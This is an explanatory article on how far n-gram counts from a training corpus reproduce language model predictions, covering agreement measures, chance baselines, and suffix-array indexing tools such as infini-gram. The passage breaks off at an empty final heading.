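# How much of language model prediction n-gram statistics explain

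## What n-gram statistics are and why they are compared with language models

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, or pieces of words, in a text. A program can predict how a new sentence will continue by counting the n-grams in a large collection of text. It looks up the sentence's last few words and gives each possible next word a probability proportional to how often it followed them in the collection. Speech recognisers used this method for decades. Large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, also predict what comes next, and they learn to do so from text whose n-grams can be counted. Researchers can therefore measure how closely the counts from a model's training text reproduce the model's predictions.

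### Predicting the next token

A language model handles a sentence such as "the tired dog slept on the floor" as a sequence of tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. According to the university lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a model's vocabulary usually contains tens of thousands of tokens, which is enough to spell out rare words and typing errors. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. The context of a token is everything that precedes it. Given the context "the tired dog slept on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, for example 0.4 to "floor", 0.2 to "sofa" and almost 0 to "of". To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

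At each position in the training text, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave "floor" a probability of 0.4, the penalty is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92; a probability of 0.9 would have made it about 0.11. The average penalty over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to reduce this average.

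This loss ties the model's predictions to counts in the training text. Suppose a context appears three times in that text, followed twice by "floor" and once by "sofa". If a model gives "floor" probability p and "sofa" the rest, its average loss over the three cases is (−2 ln p − ln(1 − p))/3. This is lowest at p = 2/3, the fraction of times "floor" came next. The average loss is 0.64 there, compared with 0.84 at p = 0.9. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves in general that minimising expected cross-entropy recovers the text's next-token probabilities if the model can express them, and otherwise recovers the nearest ones it can express.

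Some agreement between a trained model and the counts of its corpus is therefore expected. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) makes the same point about single contexts. The more often a context occurs in the training data, the more strongly the loss pushes the model's prediction towards the observed next-token frequencies. Most long contexts, however, occur only once. For these, the loss rewards complete certainty about the token that came next, and a model that matched the counts would have memorised its corpus. The loss sets no target for contexts that never occurred.

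### Predicting by counting

An n-gram model cuts the context down to its last n−1 tokens and divides one count by another:

P(next token | last n−1 tokens) = C(last n−1 tokens, then next token) / C(last n−1 tokens)

where C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus. With n = 2 the model is a bigram model and uses one token of context; with n = 3 it is a trigram model and uses two. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, point out that this ratio is the maximum likelihood estimate. Among all models that use only those n−1 tokens, it gives the training corpus the highest probability, which amounts to the lowest cross-entropy. An n-gram model thus reaches by a single division the kind of optimum that a neural network approaches step by step.

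Here is a corpus of four lines:

- the cat slept on the sofa
- the dog slept on the floor
- the dog sat on the floor
- the dog barked at the cat

The task is to continue "the tired dog slept on the". A bigram model uses only the last word, "the", which occurs eight times in the corpus: three times before "dog", twice each before "cat" and "floor", and once before "sofa". A trigram model uses the last two words, "on the", which occur together three times. Longer contexts give the following.

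| Model | Context used | Matches | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | the | 8 | dog 3/8, cat 2/8, floor 2/8, sofa 1/8 |
| Trigram | on the | 3 | floor 2/3, sofa 1/3 |
| 4-gram | slept on the | 2 | floor 1/2, sofa 1/2 |
| 5-gram | dog slept on the | 1 | floor 1 |
| 6-gram | tired dog slept on the | 0 | none |

The bigram model's most likely next token is "dog", so the sentence would say that the tired dog sleeps on the dog. The trigram model uses one more token of context and avoids this error. The 5-gram model gives "floor" a probability of 1 based on a single line. The 6-gram model gives no prediction because its context never appears in the text, which makes the formula zero divided by zero.

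The usual remedy is backoff, which drops the earliest token when the corpus does not contain the context, and repeats this until there is a match. From the full six tokens, backoff discards "the", then "tired", and stops at "dog slept on the". Versions differ in how they weight the shorter match. Backoff can only trim from the left, whereas a person would sooner delete "tired" and keep "the dog slept on the", which the second line of the corpus contains. Backoff also makes the style worse. Riis, who studies models trained on text written by other models, observes that shortening the context keeps the output fluent but makes it more generic.

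Smoothing deals with the related problem of word sequences that are missing from the corpus. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers". The plain ratio of counts gives the phrase probability zero, which makes the probability of any text containing it zero. Smoothing methods move a little probability from the sequences in the corpus to the missing ones. Interpolation, a similar method, takes a weighted average of the bigram, trigram and other predictions, so that the result doesn't depend on a single length of context.

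Most possible n-grams are missing even from corpora far larger than these four lines. Jurafsky and Martin count 884,647 words in Shakespeare's works, 29,066 of them distinct, which makes some 844 million possible bigrams and about 7 × 10^17 possible 4-grams. Nearly all of these never occur. After their 4-gram model of Shakespeare produces "It cannot be", it has only six possible continuations, and one of the sentences it generates copies words directly from *King John*. Hanada tested a far larger corpus, the web, with a search engine in December 2023. "I am a spy" had 1,260,000 exact matches, and "I am a spy but you" had six. "I was born in Yokohama and went to a high school in Tokyo" had none, even though Yokohama has almost four million inhabitants and is within half an hour of Tokyo by train.

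Short contexts avoid the problem but lose information. Given Hanada's example, "London is the biggest city in", a trigram model uses only "city in", so it may well continue with "India". Longer contexts improve prediction as long as the corpus contains enough examples of them. Jurafsky and Martin fitted models to 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured their perplexity on new text from the same newspaper. (Perplexity is the loss expressed as an effective number of equally likely choices; lower is better.) It fell from 962 for single-word frequencies to 170 for bigrams and 109 for trigrams. Hanada puts the practical limit of the classic method at n = 4 or 5. A data structure called a suffix array now lets researchers count sequences of any length in corpora of trillions of tokens, but a long sequence may still not appear in the corpus.

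### From Markov to the transformer

The Russian mathematician Andrei Markov made the first such count by hand. He took 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, marked each as a vowel or a consonant, and calculated how probable a vowel was given the one or two letters before it. He reported the results to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg on 23 January 1913, according to American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013). He wanted to extend probability theory from independent events, such as coin tosses, to events that depend on earlier ones.

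Claude Shannon applied the idea to language in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), where he built a series of artificial texts, each using more of the statistics of English than the last. Drawing letters at their ordinary frequencies gave "OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS". Choosing each word by how often it follows the previous one gave "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Shannon noticed that the samples hold together over about twice the span used to make them, so local statistics can seem to capture more of the language than they do. He also ran into the shortage of counts. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, his later attempt to measure how predictable English is, he warned that as the stretches of text get longer, the estimates become erratic and depend more on the kind of text.

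From 1956, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that Markov processes might be useful in engineering but could never be a complete model of what people know about grammar. According to Jurafsky and Martin, his arguments led many linguists to ignore statistical models for decades. Engineers revived these models in the 1970s, when Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University independently built speech recognisers around n-grams, which helped determine which of two similar-sounding phrases was likelier. The term "language model" in this sense comes from the IBM group. Smoothed n-gram models were also used in machine translation, and by 2006 Google had published counts of five-word sequences from a trillion words of web text.

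Jurafsky and Martin give two reasons why neural networks displaced n-gram models. The number of possible n-grams grows exponentially with n, and an n-gram model can't apply what it learned from one context to another unless the words are identical. In a table of counts, "sleepy dog" is no more similar to "tired dog" than "Tuesday dog" is. A neural model represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers), and training moves words that occur in similar surroundings towards similar vectors. What the model learns from "the sleepy dog slept on the floor" therefore also affects its predictions about a tired dog, even if "tired dog" never occurs in the corpus.

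Recurrent networks, the first neural models to process text in order, carried a running summary of it from token to token. According to Hanada, simple recurrent networks typically lost information about a word within about ten steps, and a later design, the LSTM, extended this to several hundred. The transformer, the architecture of current language models, replaces the running summary with an operation called attention. At each position, attention computes a weight for every token in the context so far, based on the tokens themselves, and combines their vectors in proportion to these weights. In "London is the biggest city in", a large weight on "London" can make the name available where the model predicts the next word, however many words lie between. Many layers of attention, with further computation in between, produce vectors that represent each word as used in its particular context.

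A transformer's context is also finite (2,048 tokens in the models that Nguyen trained), so strictly speaking it is still a Markov model with a very long memory. An n-gram model takes its probabilities from a table of counts, but no corpus could fill such a table for contexts that long. The transformer has to compute probabilities for contexts that occurred once or never, and how it does so is the open question.

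### What it would mean for counts to explain a prediction

Hanada maintains that good prediction takes a great deal of knowledge. To continue "Messi is greater than", it helps to know that people compare Messi with Maradona and Ronaldo, and that after a discussion of the 2022 World Cup final the next word could be "Mbappé". But Hanada also grants that an n-gram model should work perfectly if it has a long enough context and a corpus so large that every reasonable sentence appears in it several times. Such a model would need no understanding of football, so good prediction doesn't in principle prove that a model does more than count. In practice, the extent to which counting explains a language model's predictions depends on how many of them the counts from a real corpus can reproduce. If the counts reproduced the predictions, one could describe the model's behaviour as looking up what usually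 comes next, without appealing to grammar, facts or reasoning. Any predictions the counts can't reproduce must come from something else.

Knowing how much n-gram statistics explain has practical uses. Nguyen notes that models do better on tasks whose subject matter appears often in their training data, and that relying on training statistics can make them brittle. One example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". Left-to-right counts would fail in the same way, since the number of times "B" followed "A is" gives no information about what follows "B is".

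But "the counts explain the prediction" can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that the prediction matches one that someone can compute from counts. Suppose a transformer continues "the tired dog slept on the" with "floor" at 0.64 and "sofa" at 0.31. The trigram row of the table above gives 2/3 and 1/3, which is very close and enough to support this claim. Nguyen calls this "description" and is explicit that it works after the fact and case by case. The investigator looks at the model's prediction first and then picks the row that fits, so a good fit means less with hundreds of candidate rows than with four.

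A stronger claim is that one could have predicted which n-gram would match the model. This requires a reason, before running the model, to expect the trigram here and perhaps the 4-gram in the next sentence. Nguyen reserves the word "explanation" for this kind of prediction. The obvious rule, always using the longest match, would have picked the 5-gram, which identifies the model's most likely token but gives the wrong probabilities, with "floor" at 1.

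The strongest claim is that the network itself computes the n-gram counts, or something equivalent to them. Matching outputs cannot establish this, because different procedures can give the same answer. The transformer might have stored how often "floor" and "sofa" follow "on the", or it might have arrived at similar numbers from what it has learned about animals and furniture. Changing the sentence gives a partial test. Replacing "dog" with "senator" leaves a trigram prediction unchanged, so if the transformer's prediction changes, it was not computing only the trigram. If the prediction stays the same, one still has to look inside the network to learn why. Riis uses n-gram models to work out what happens when generated text feeds back into training data, but explicitly does not claim that transformers work like them, and presents the n-gram case as an idealisation that can be solved exactly.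 A network could also hold n-gram statistics in some of its parts and still make a prediction unlike any based on n-gram counts, because other parts changed the result.

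## Choosing a measure of agreement

The transformer in the example above gave "floor" a probability of 0.64 and "sofa" 0.31, while the trigram counts gave them 2/3 and 1/3. Both ranked "floor" first, and moving 5% of the probability would make the two predictions identical. Yet the KL divergence, another common measure, is infinite. A score for how well counts match a model is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used and what two unrelated predictors would score on it.

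### Comparing two predictions

Top-1 agreement asks only whether two predictors have the same most likely token. Counts often produce ties, as when "slept on the" precedes "floor" once and "sofa" once, so the definition has to cover them. Nguyen uses a fraction:

top-1 agreement = |argmax(p) ∩ argmax(q)| / |argmax(p) ∪ argmax(q)|

Here p is the model's distribution, q is the distribution computed from n-gram counts, and argmax is the set of tokens that share the highest probability. The transformer's set contains only "floor", and the 4-gram's contains "floor" and "sofa". The sets share one of two tokens, so the score is 1/2. Without ties, the score is 1 or 0, and its average over many contexts is the percentage of contexts in which the top tokens match.

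Total variation distance uses all the probabilities:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. It is the amount of probability one would have to move between tokens to turn p into q, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common.

These two measures can contradict each other. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and the model gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) while the counts give (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The differences are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the distance is only 0.2, but the top tokens differ and top-1 agreement is 0. Now suppose the model gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the counts give (1, 0, 0). The differences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.6. Top-1 agreement is perfect, although the counts put all the probability on the first token and the model gives it only 0.4. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025),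 in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give a more extreme case of the first kind, in which two models assign probabilities (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) to the same two answers. The models are almost identical but never agree on the top answer.

The second kind is common with n-gram models, because long contexts often have only one continuation in the corpus. As Nguyen points out, if the model divides its probability equally among n tokens, its distance from a prediction that puts all its probability on one of them is (n − 1)/n, which is already 0.5 for two tokens. Top-1 agreement alone would also reward a useless set of rules, with one rule for each token in the vocabulary that gives that token probability 1. Such a set would contain a top-1 match for every prediction any model could make. Nguyen reports distances alongside the percentages to rule this out.

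The distance can also be large because a context occurs too rarely for its counts to be reliable. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compares exact counts with the predictions of Pythia, a family of language models whose training text is public. When a context has a single continuation in that text, the distance is one minus the probability the model gave that continuation. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once, and the distance for the largest Pythia model is 1.00. Many words could reasonably follow "like", but the corpus contains only one of them. The mean distance can obscure such cases. A mean of 0.5 could come from mediocre matches everywhere, or from perfect matches on half the contexts and complete failures on the rest, so Izzo plots the full distribution of distances.

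A third measure, L∞, is the largest difference in probability on any single token. In both three-token examples it equals the total variation distance, but the two can differ greatly when predictions are flat. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens and the counts spread theirs evenly over 1,000 others. The distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, but no token's probability differs by more than 0.001. An untrained model, which gives every token about the same probability, would therefore look close by L∞ to any rule whose predictions are also flat. For this reason Nguyen doesn't use L∞ to follow models through training.

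The choice of measure also affects results for trained models. Nguyen tested two 1.4-billion-parameter models, one trained on Wikipedia and one on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each context, Nguyen picked the count-based prediction closest to the model's from several hundred candidates. The average total variation distance between the two was 0.274 on TinyStories and 0.388 on Wikipedia, while the average L∞ distance was 0.157 and 0.150. The counts therefore seem to describe the children's stories much better by total variation, but Wikipedia slightly better by L∞. The likely reason is that the next word is harder to guess in an encyclopedia, which makes the predictions flatter.

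### Why KL divergence becomes infinite

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

The KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is the extra loss from predicting with q when the tokens actually come from p. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) prefer it to next-symbol accuracy because it compares whole distributions and is the quantity that training minimises. It is not strictly a distance, since KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) usually differ.

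When q comes from counts, the fraction p(t)/q(t) can have a zero denominator. In the opening example, the transformer assigns a total probability of 0.05 to tokens other than "floor" and "sofa", but the trigram counts give all of those tokens zero. Dividing a positive probability by zero makes the sum infinite, and a single context like this makes the average over a whole text infinite too.

Reversing the order solves the problem, because tokens with zero probability under the counts then contribute nothing, and a transformer never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. In this direction the divergence is about 0.05. Svete and colleagues, who trained transformers on text generated by random n-gram models, also put the n-gram model first in the formula. But this order changes what the divergence measures. KL(q‖p) measures how well the transformer predicts what the counts predict, and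 it is barely affected by tokens that the transformer gives some probability but that have zero probability under the counts.

Smoothing also makes KL divergence finite, but the value then depends on the smoothing. Suppose the transformer puts its remaining 0.05 of probability on one token. If smoothing raises that token's count-based probability from zero to one in a million, the token adds 0.54 to KL(p‖q). If smoothing raises it to one in a billion, the token adds 0.89. Nguyen chose total variation distance to avoid these problems, since it is symmetric and never exceeds 1, so a few extreme contexts can't dominate an average.

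The measures give the following values for the three pairs of predictions used so far, with KL in natural logarithms.

| Model | Counts | Top-1 | Total variation | L∞ | KL(model‖counts) | KL(counts‖model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | infinite | 0.92 |
| even over 1,000 tokens | even over 1,000 others | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | infinite | infinite |

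### Measures that depend on a text

Correlation uses only one probability from each prediction, the one given to the word that actually came next. The researcher lists the log-probabilities that each predictor gave to these words throughout a text, then calculates how closely the two lists rise and fall together. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) did this in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* for more than 1,400 versions of language models and for n-grams up to n = 5. The method suits such a wide comparison because it works for whole words, so it can include models that divide text into different tokens. KL divergence, by contrast, needs both models to have the same vocabulary.

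Two models' log-probabilities can be perfectly correlated even when their distributions are far apart. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) illustrates this with two models that predict from word frequencies alone and differ only in temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a distribution. Suppose one model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other raises each to the fifth power and rescales, giving about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The second model's log-probabilities are five times the first's plus a constant, so the correlation is perfect, even though the total variation distance is 0.42. Conversely, two untrained models both give nearly uniform predictions, but their small deviations from uniform are random, so their correlation is close to zero even though the distributions are similar.

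R² is the share of the variation in the model's log-probabilities that a fitted formula accounts for. With one predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 gives an R² of 0.49. With several predictors, a regression first chooses the weights that fit the model best. A high R² therefore means that some rescaled combination of the predictors tracks the model. It doesn't show that the counts alone give the same probabilities as the model. The 98% that Michaelov and colleagues report is a peak R² from early in training, for a regression that combined 5-gram counts with word frequency and similarity in meaning.

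Loss on real text scores each predictor separately, so equal losses don't imply equal predictions. If the next word is "floor", a predictor that gives half its probability to "floor" and half to "sofa" has the same loss as one that gives half to "floor" and half to "dog". Fehlauer and colleagues compared Pythia training runs that differed in random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. They found that between about step 256 and step 2,000, every run got better at predicting text while the runs' predictions grew less alike.

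Loss has the same problem with zeros as KL divergence, because the penalty is infinite whenever a token occurs that the counts gave zero probability. For this reason, *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024), which introduces an n-gram model with no upper limit on n, reports perplexity only for a weighted average of the n-gram model's predictions and a neural model's. If the average does better than the neural model alone, the counts contain useful information that the neural model missed. The improvement is also evidence that the two models disagree, because averaging identical predictions would change nothing.

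### What unrelated predictors would score

A language model and an n-gram model can agree on many tokens without working in similar ways, because both are good at predicting the same text. Suppose the language model correctly predicts 70% of the tokens and the n-gram model 60%. They agree whenever both are right. The language model is wrong on 30% of tokens and the n-gram model on 40%, so even if they are never wrong on the same token, both are right on the remaining 30%. If their successes are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Any mistakes they share add to this agreement.

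Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied this reasoning to image recognition, where they wanted to know whether neural networks and people misjudge the same pictures. They correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If 42% agreement is expected by chance, an observed 60% gives a κ of about 0.31, so the 60% is much less impressive than it sounds. Correcting for chance matters more as predictors improve. Goel and colleagues note that two independent models will agree on at least 25% of items if each is right half the time, and on at least 81% if each is right 90% of the time.

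Geirhos and colleagues record only whether each answer is right or wrong, so they would also count the 12% of tokens that both predictors get wrong as agreement, and would expect 54% agreement. Goel and colleagues object that two models can give different wrong answers. Because language models have tens of thousands of possible wrong tokens, 42% is the more natural starting point for them, though it is probably too low because many wrong guesses will be the same few common words.

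The chance level is also too low because some tokens, such as the last piece of "refrigerator", are easy for any predictor. Suppose two predictors are always right on an easy 40% of the text. On the rest, one is right half the time and the other a third of the time, independently. Their overall accuracies are 70% and 60%, so by chance they would both be right on 42% of tokens, but they are both right on 50%. Agreement above the chance level may therefore only mean that the text has easy and hard parts. Disagreement is more informative. Geirhos and colleagues argue that systems with the same strategy must make similar errors, so two predictors whose errors coincide no more often than chance must work differently.

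### Other training runs and other corpora

A second reference point is how closely the model's predictions match those from another training run. Nguyen trained the same model five times, with the data in a different order each time, and called the average distance between the runs' predictions the model variance. If two runs are 0.4 apart in total variation distance, no single count-based prediction can be closer than 0.2 to both, because its distances to the two runs must add up to at least 0.4. Some of the gap between a model and the counts therefore comes from variation between training runs, which no statistic of the corpus could predict.

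How much of the gap between a model and the n-gram counts comes from randomness in training depends on the model and the token. For the 70-million-parameter Pythia, Izzo found that the average distance between runs was greater than the average distance between the model and the counts. For the two larger models in the comparison, the distance between runs was smaller, so randomness in training can't account for the whole gap. According to Fehlauer and colleagues, separate runs end up close to each other on frequent tokens, but further apart on rare ones than they were before training.

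KL values in particular need a scale because they have no upper limit. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence between many pairs of models from the probabilities they gave to 10,000 texts. Runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia with different seeds differed by about 0.1 bits per byte. Pythia models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7, and random pairs from all model types had a median divergence of 2.2. For correlation, the reference point is high. Michaelov and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the same text, and from step 80 onwards the correlations between their log-probabilities were at least 0.93, even between different kinds.

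The third comparison uses counts from a corpus that the model never saw. If counts from the model's own training data explain its predictions, counts from other text should do worse. Michaelov and colleagues repeated their regressions using one collection of web text for models trained on another, and vice versa, and the fit hardly changed. Their result therefore concerns the statistics of English in general more than those of a particular training set. The result could differ for longer sequences, because a run of ten words is much more likely than a run of two to appear in only one corpus.

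### Agreement with a text and agreement with a model

Liu and colleagues report that their n-gram model agrees with human-written text on 47% of tokens. They count a token as correct if the n-gram model gave it a probability above 0.5. This measurement involves no neural language model, but popular summaries tend to confuse it with a claim that n-gram counts reproduce 47% of a language model's predictions. The two quantities are only loosely related. If a language model were right on 70% of the same tokens, its top-1 agreement with the n-gram model could be anything from 17% to 77%. It would be 17% if the two models were right on the same tokens as rarely as possible, and 77% if the language model were right wherever the n-gram model was and they made the same mistake wherever both were wrong.

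On stories kept out of training, Nguyen found that the language model's top choice was the actual next token 69.6% of the time, while the best-fitting counting rules matched the model's top choice up to 79% of the time. On Wikipedia, the figures were 54.9% and 68%. The rules must therefore have matched the model's wrong predictions on at least 9% of all tokens in the stories. Measuring only accuracy on the text would not have shown this, though it is less surprising given that Nguyen chose each rule to fit the model's prediction.

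If a language model generates text by always picking the most likely token, an n-gram model that predicts the text also predicts the language model's top choices. If the language model samples tokens according to their probabilities, many of them are not its top choice, and the n-gram model may miss a token even though both models agree on which one was most likely. In both cases the contexts are the language model's own writing, which may be easier or harder to find in a corpus than human writing.

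## Counting n-grams in a training corpus

All of these measures compare the model's prediction with one computed from counts. To compute that prediction for a real language model, a researcher has to obtain the model's training text, split it into the model's tokens and build an index that can count any sequence. The researcher also has to decide what to do when a context doesn't appear in the training text and, for tests on new text, make sure the index doesn't contain that text. Most mistakes in these steps produce wrong but plausible numbers without an error message.

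### Obtaining the corpus

The developers of the Pythia and OLMo models publish their training text. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which has about 383 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 mostly on OLMo-mix-1124, which has 4.6 trillion. *The COUNT* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) released counts of sequences of up to six tokens in the whole pretraining corpus of OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3. The training text of GPT-2 and Llama 2 is not public. The developers of the strongest models of 2026 don't publish theirs either, so nobody outside those companies can compare these models' predictions with n-gram counts from their training text. Published results therefore come from weaker models.

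Another corpus can replace the training corpus only if the sequences are short. Michaelov and colleagues found that swapping corpora hardly changed the fit, but they counted sequences of at most five words. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from six classic novels in both OLMo-mix and the Pile. The rank correlation between the two sets of counts was only 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared roughly 100 times in OLMo-mix, ten times as often as in the Pile, while a sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared 5 times in OLMo-mix and 14 times in the Pile.

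N-gram counts also depend on the version of the corpus. The Pile has a second version with duplicate documents removed, which contains 238 billion tokens, and there are Pythia models for each version. An index of the full Pile would overstate how often popular text appeared in the training data of a model trained on the smaller version.

### Using the model's tokenizer

A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and each family of models tends to have its own. An index of tokens finds a sequence only if the token boundaries match. In the public service that Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documents, a search for "a" counts only the token for the word "a" with a space before it, not every letter "a" in the corpus. *Counting Clues* (2025) notes that a leading space or a capital letter changes the tokens and therefore the count, so a single word may need several searches.

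Tokenizers also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. The Pile's validation set has 394 million tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer and 383 million with GPT-2's. Five tokens of context may therefore cover different stretches of text for different models. Liu and colleagues built three versions of their index because the models they studied used three tokenizers. The public index of the Pile's training text uses Llama 2's tokenizer, but Pythia uses a different one. To compute next-token probabilities for Pythia, a researcher has to build another index or compare whole words, as Michaelov and colleagues did.

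### How a suffix array counts

The classic way to store n-gram counts is a table with one row for each distinct sequence. The table becomes impractically large as n grows. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes, and every other value of n would require a separate table.

A suffix array stores no counts at all. It is a sorted list of positions in the text. Take the text "aabaca", treat each letter as a token and number the positions from 0. The suffix at a position is everything from there to the end of the text. In alphabetical order, the suffixes are:

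| Position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 5 | a |
| 0 | aabaca |
| 1 | abaca |
| 3 | aca |
| 2 | baca |
| 4 | ca |

The suffix array is the left-hand column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The right-hand column doesn't need to be stored, because a program can read each suffix from the text. Every occurrence of a sequence is the beginning of a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The suffixes that begin with "a" fill the first four rows, so "a" occurs four times. Only one row begins with "ab", so the proportion of "a"s followed by "b" is 1/4. The four include the "a" at the end of the text, which has nothing after it. In a real corpus, a special token marks the boundary between documents, so even the last word of a document has a continuation.

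To count a sequence, a program only has to find the first and last suffixes in the sorted list that begin with it. For each one, it compares the sequence with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the suffix it is looking for, and repeats with the half that remains. Each search takes about 40 steps for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

### What an index costs

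Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues built, uses two bytes for each token of text and five for each position in the suffix array. At seven bytes per token, the index of RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up about 10 terabytes. Building it took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. The index stays on disk, and searching it requires no graphics processor. Researchers can add or subtract the counts from two indexes without sorting anything again.

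Counting a sequence in RedPajama takes about 20 milliseconds, whether it has two tokens or a thousand. A longest-match prediction is slower, because the engine first has to find how much of the context the corpus contains. Computing the probability of one token this way takes 135 milliseconds. Computing the whole next-token distribution takes 180 milliseconds, so a million distributions would take about 50 hours. When the engine processes consecutive tokens of a document, the time for a single probability falls to 20 milliseconds, because the longest match can grow by at most one token at each step.

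*INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces storage with an FM-index, a structure common in genetics. It stores a compressed rearrangement of the text and one in every 32 entries of the suffix array, then works out the missing entries during a search. The index is 0.44 times the size of the corpus, or 7% of the size of an ordinary suffix-array index. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine. But searches can be slow, taking as long as 0.4 seconds even for short strings and up to 25 seconds for strings of length 1,000.

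Infini-gram mini also searches raw text instead of tokens, so one index works for any model. But a search for "the floor" will also find "the flooring". The index is therefore better for finding long passages than for estimating next-token probabilities, which depend on where each token ends.

*Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) shortened the construction time by sorting on a graphics processor. These processors sort quickly but have little memory, so Cascade first divides the suffixes into groups by their opening tokens. Each group occupies its own part of the final list, so the groups don't need to be merged. Within each group, the processor compares the first 16 tokens of the suffixes, then 32, then 64, until no ties remain. Cascade indexed C4, a 198-billion-token web corpus, in 23 minutes and the deduplicated Pile in 37. On the same server, infini-gram's software took 104 and 134 minutes.

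Khan and Pandey also found that infini-gram's software compares only the first 50,000 tokens when it merges sorted blocks, so it may put suffixes with a longer shared beginning in the wrong order. The deduplicated Pile contains such suffixes because it repeats one stretch of 2.2 million tokens. The wrong order can't change the count of any sequence shorter than 50,000 tokens, so it doesn't affect n-gram comparisons. The two systems returned the same counts in every batch of searches that Khan and Pandey ran.

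### Choosing a backoff scheme

After indexing the corpus, the researcher still has to choose how to handle sequences that don't appear in it. In these formulas, h is the context, h′ is the context without its earliest token, w is a possible next token and C is a count.

Katz backoff, which Slava Katz published in 1987, saves some probability for tokens that never followed the context:

P(w | h) = C\*(h, w) / C(h), if C(h, w) > 0

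P(w | h) = α(h) P(w | h′), if C(h, w) = 0

C\* is the count after a small reduction. The reductions free some probability, which the factor α(h) distributes among the other tokens so that the total is 1. If the context never occurs, the method uses the shorter context directly.

Stupid backoff (its real name) makes no reductions and replaces α(h) with a constant:

S(w | h) = C(h, w) / C(h), if C(h, w) > 0

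S(w | h) = 0.4 S(w | h′), if C(h, w) = 0

When no context remains, S is the token's share of the whole corpus. Engineers at Google introduced the method in 2007 because it takes little computation for very large corpora. Its results are scores rather than probabilities, since they needn't add up to 1.

The longest-match model shortens the context only until the corpus contains it:

P(w | h) = C(s, w) / C(s)

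Here s is the longest ending of h that occurs in the corpus. The model uses s for every possible next token, even those that never followed it. Katz and stupid backoff choose a context length separately for each token, so their estimates for one context can come from different lengths. Katz backoff needs α(h) to make these estimates sum to 1, and stupid backoff omits this correction. The longest-match model's probabilities already sum to 1, because the counts of the tokens that followed s add up to the count of s.

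The table applies all three to the context "on the" in the four-line corpus from the first section. For simplicity, the Katz row subtracts 0.5 from each count instead of using Katz's more elaborate reductions, and it uses plain bigram probabilities for the shorter context.

| Scheme | floor | sofa | dog | cat | all other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz backoff | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 | 1 |
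| Stupid backoff | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.36 |
| Longest match | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The stupid backoff scores sum to 1.36, so they need rescaling before one can compute total variation distance from them. Unscaled scores are adequate for the correlations that Michaelov and colleagues calculated, which use only the score of the word that came next. Magnusson and colleagues also leave the scores unscaled. They feed them into a language model as an extra input, which doesn't have to be a probability.

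### Effective n and sparse estimates

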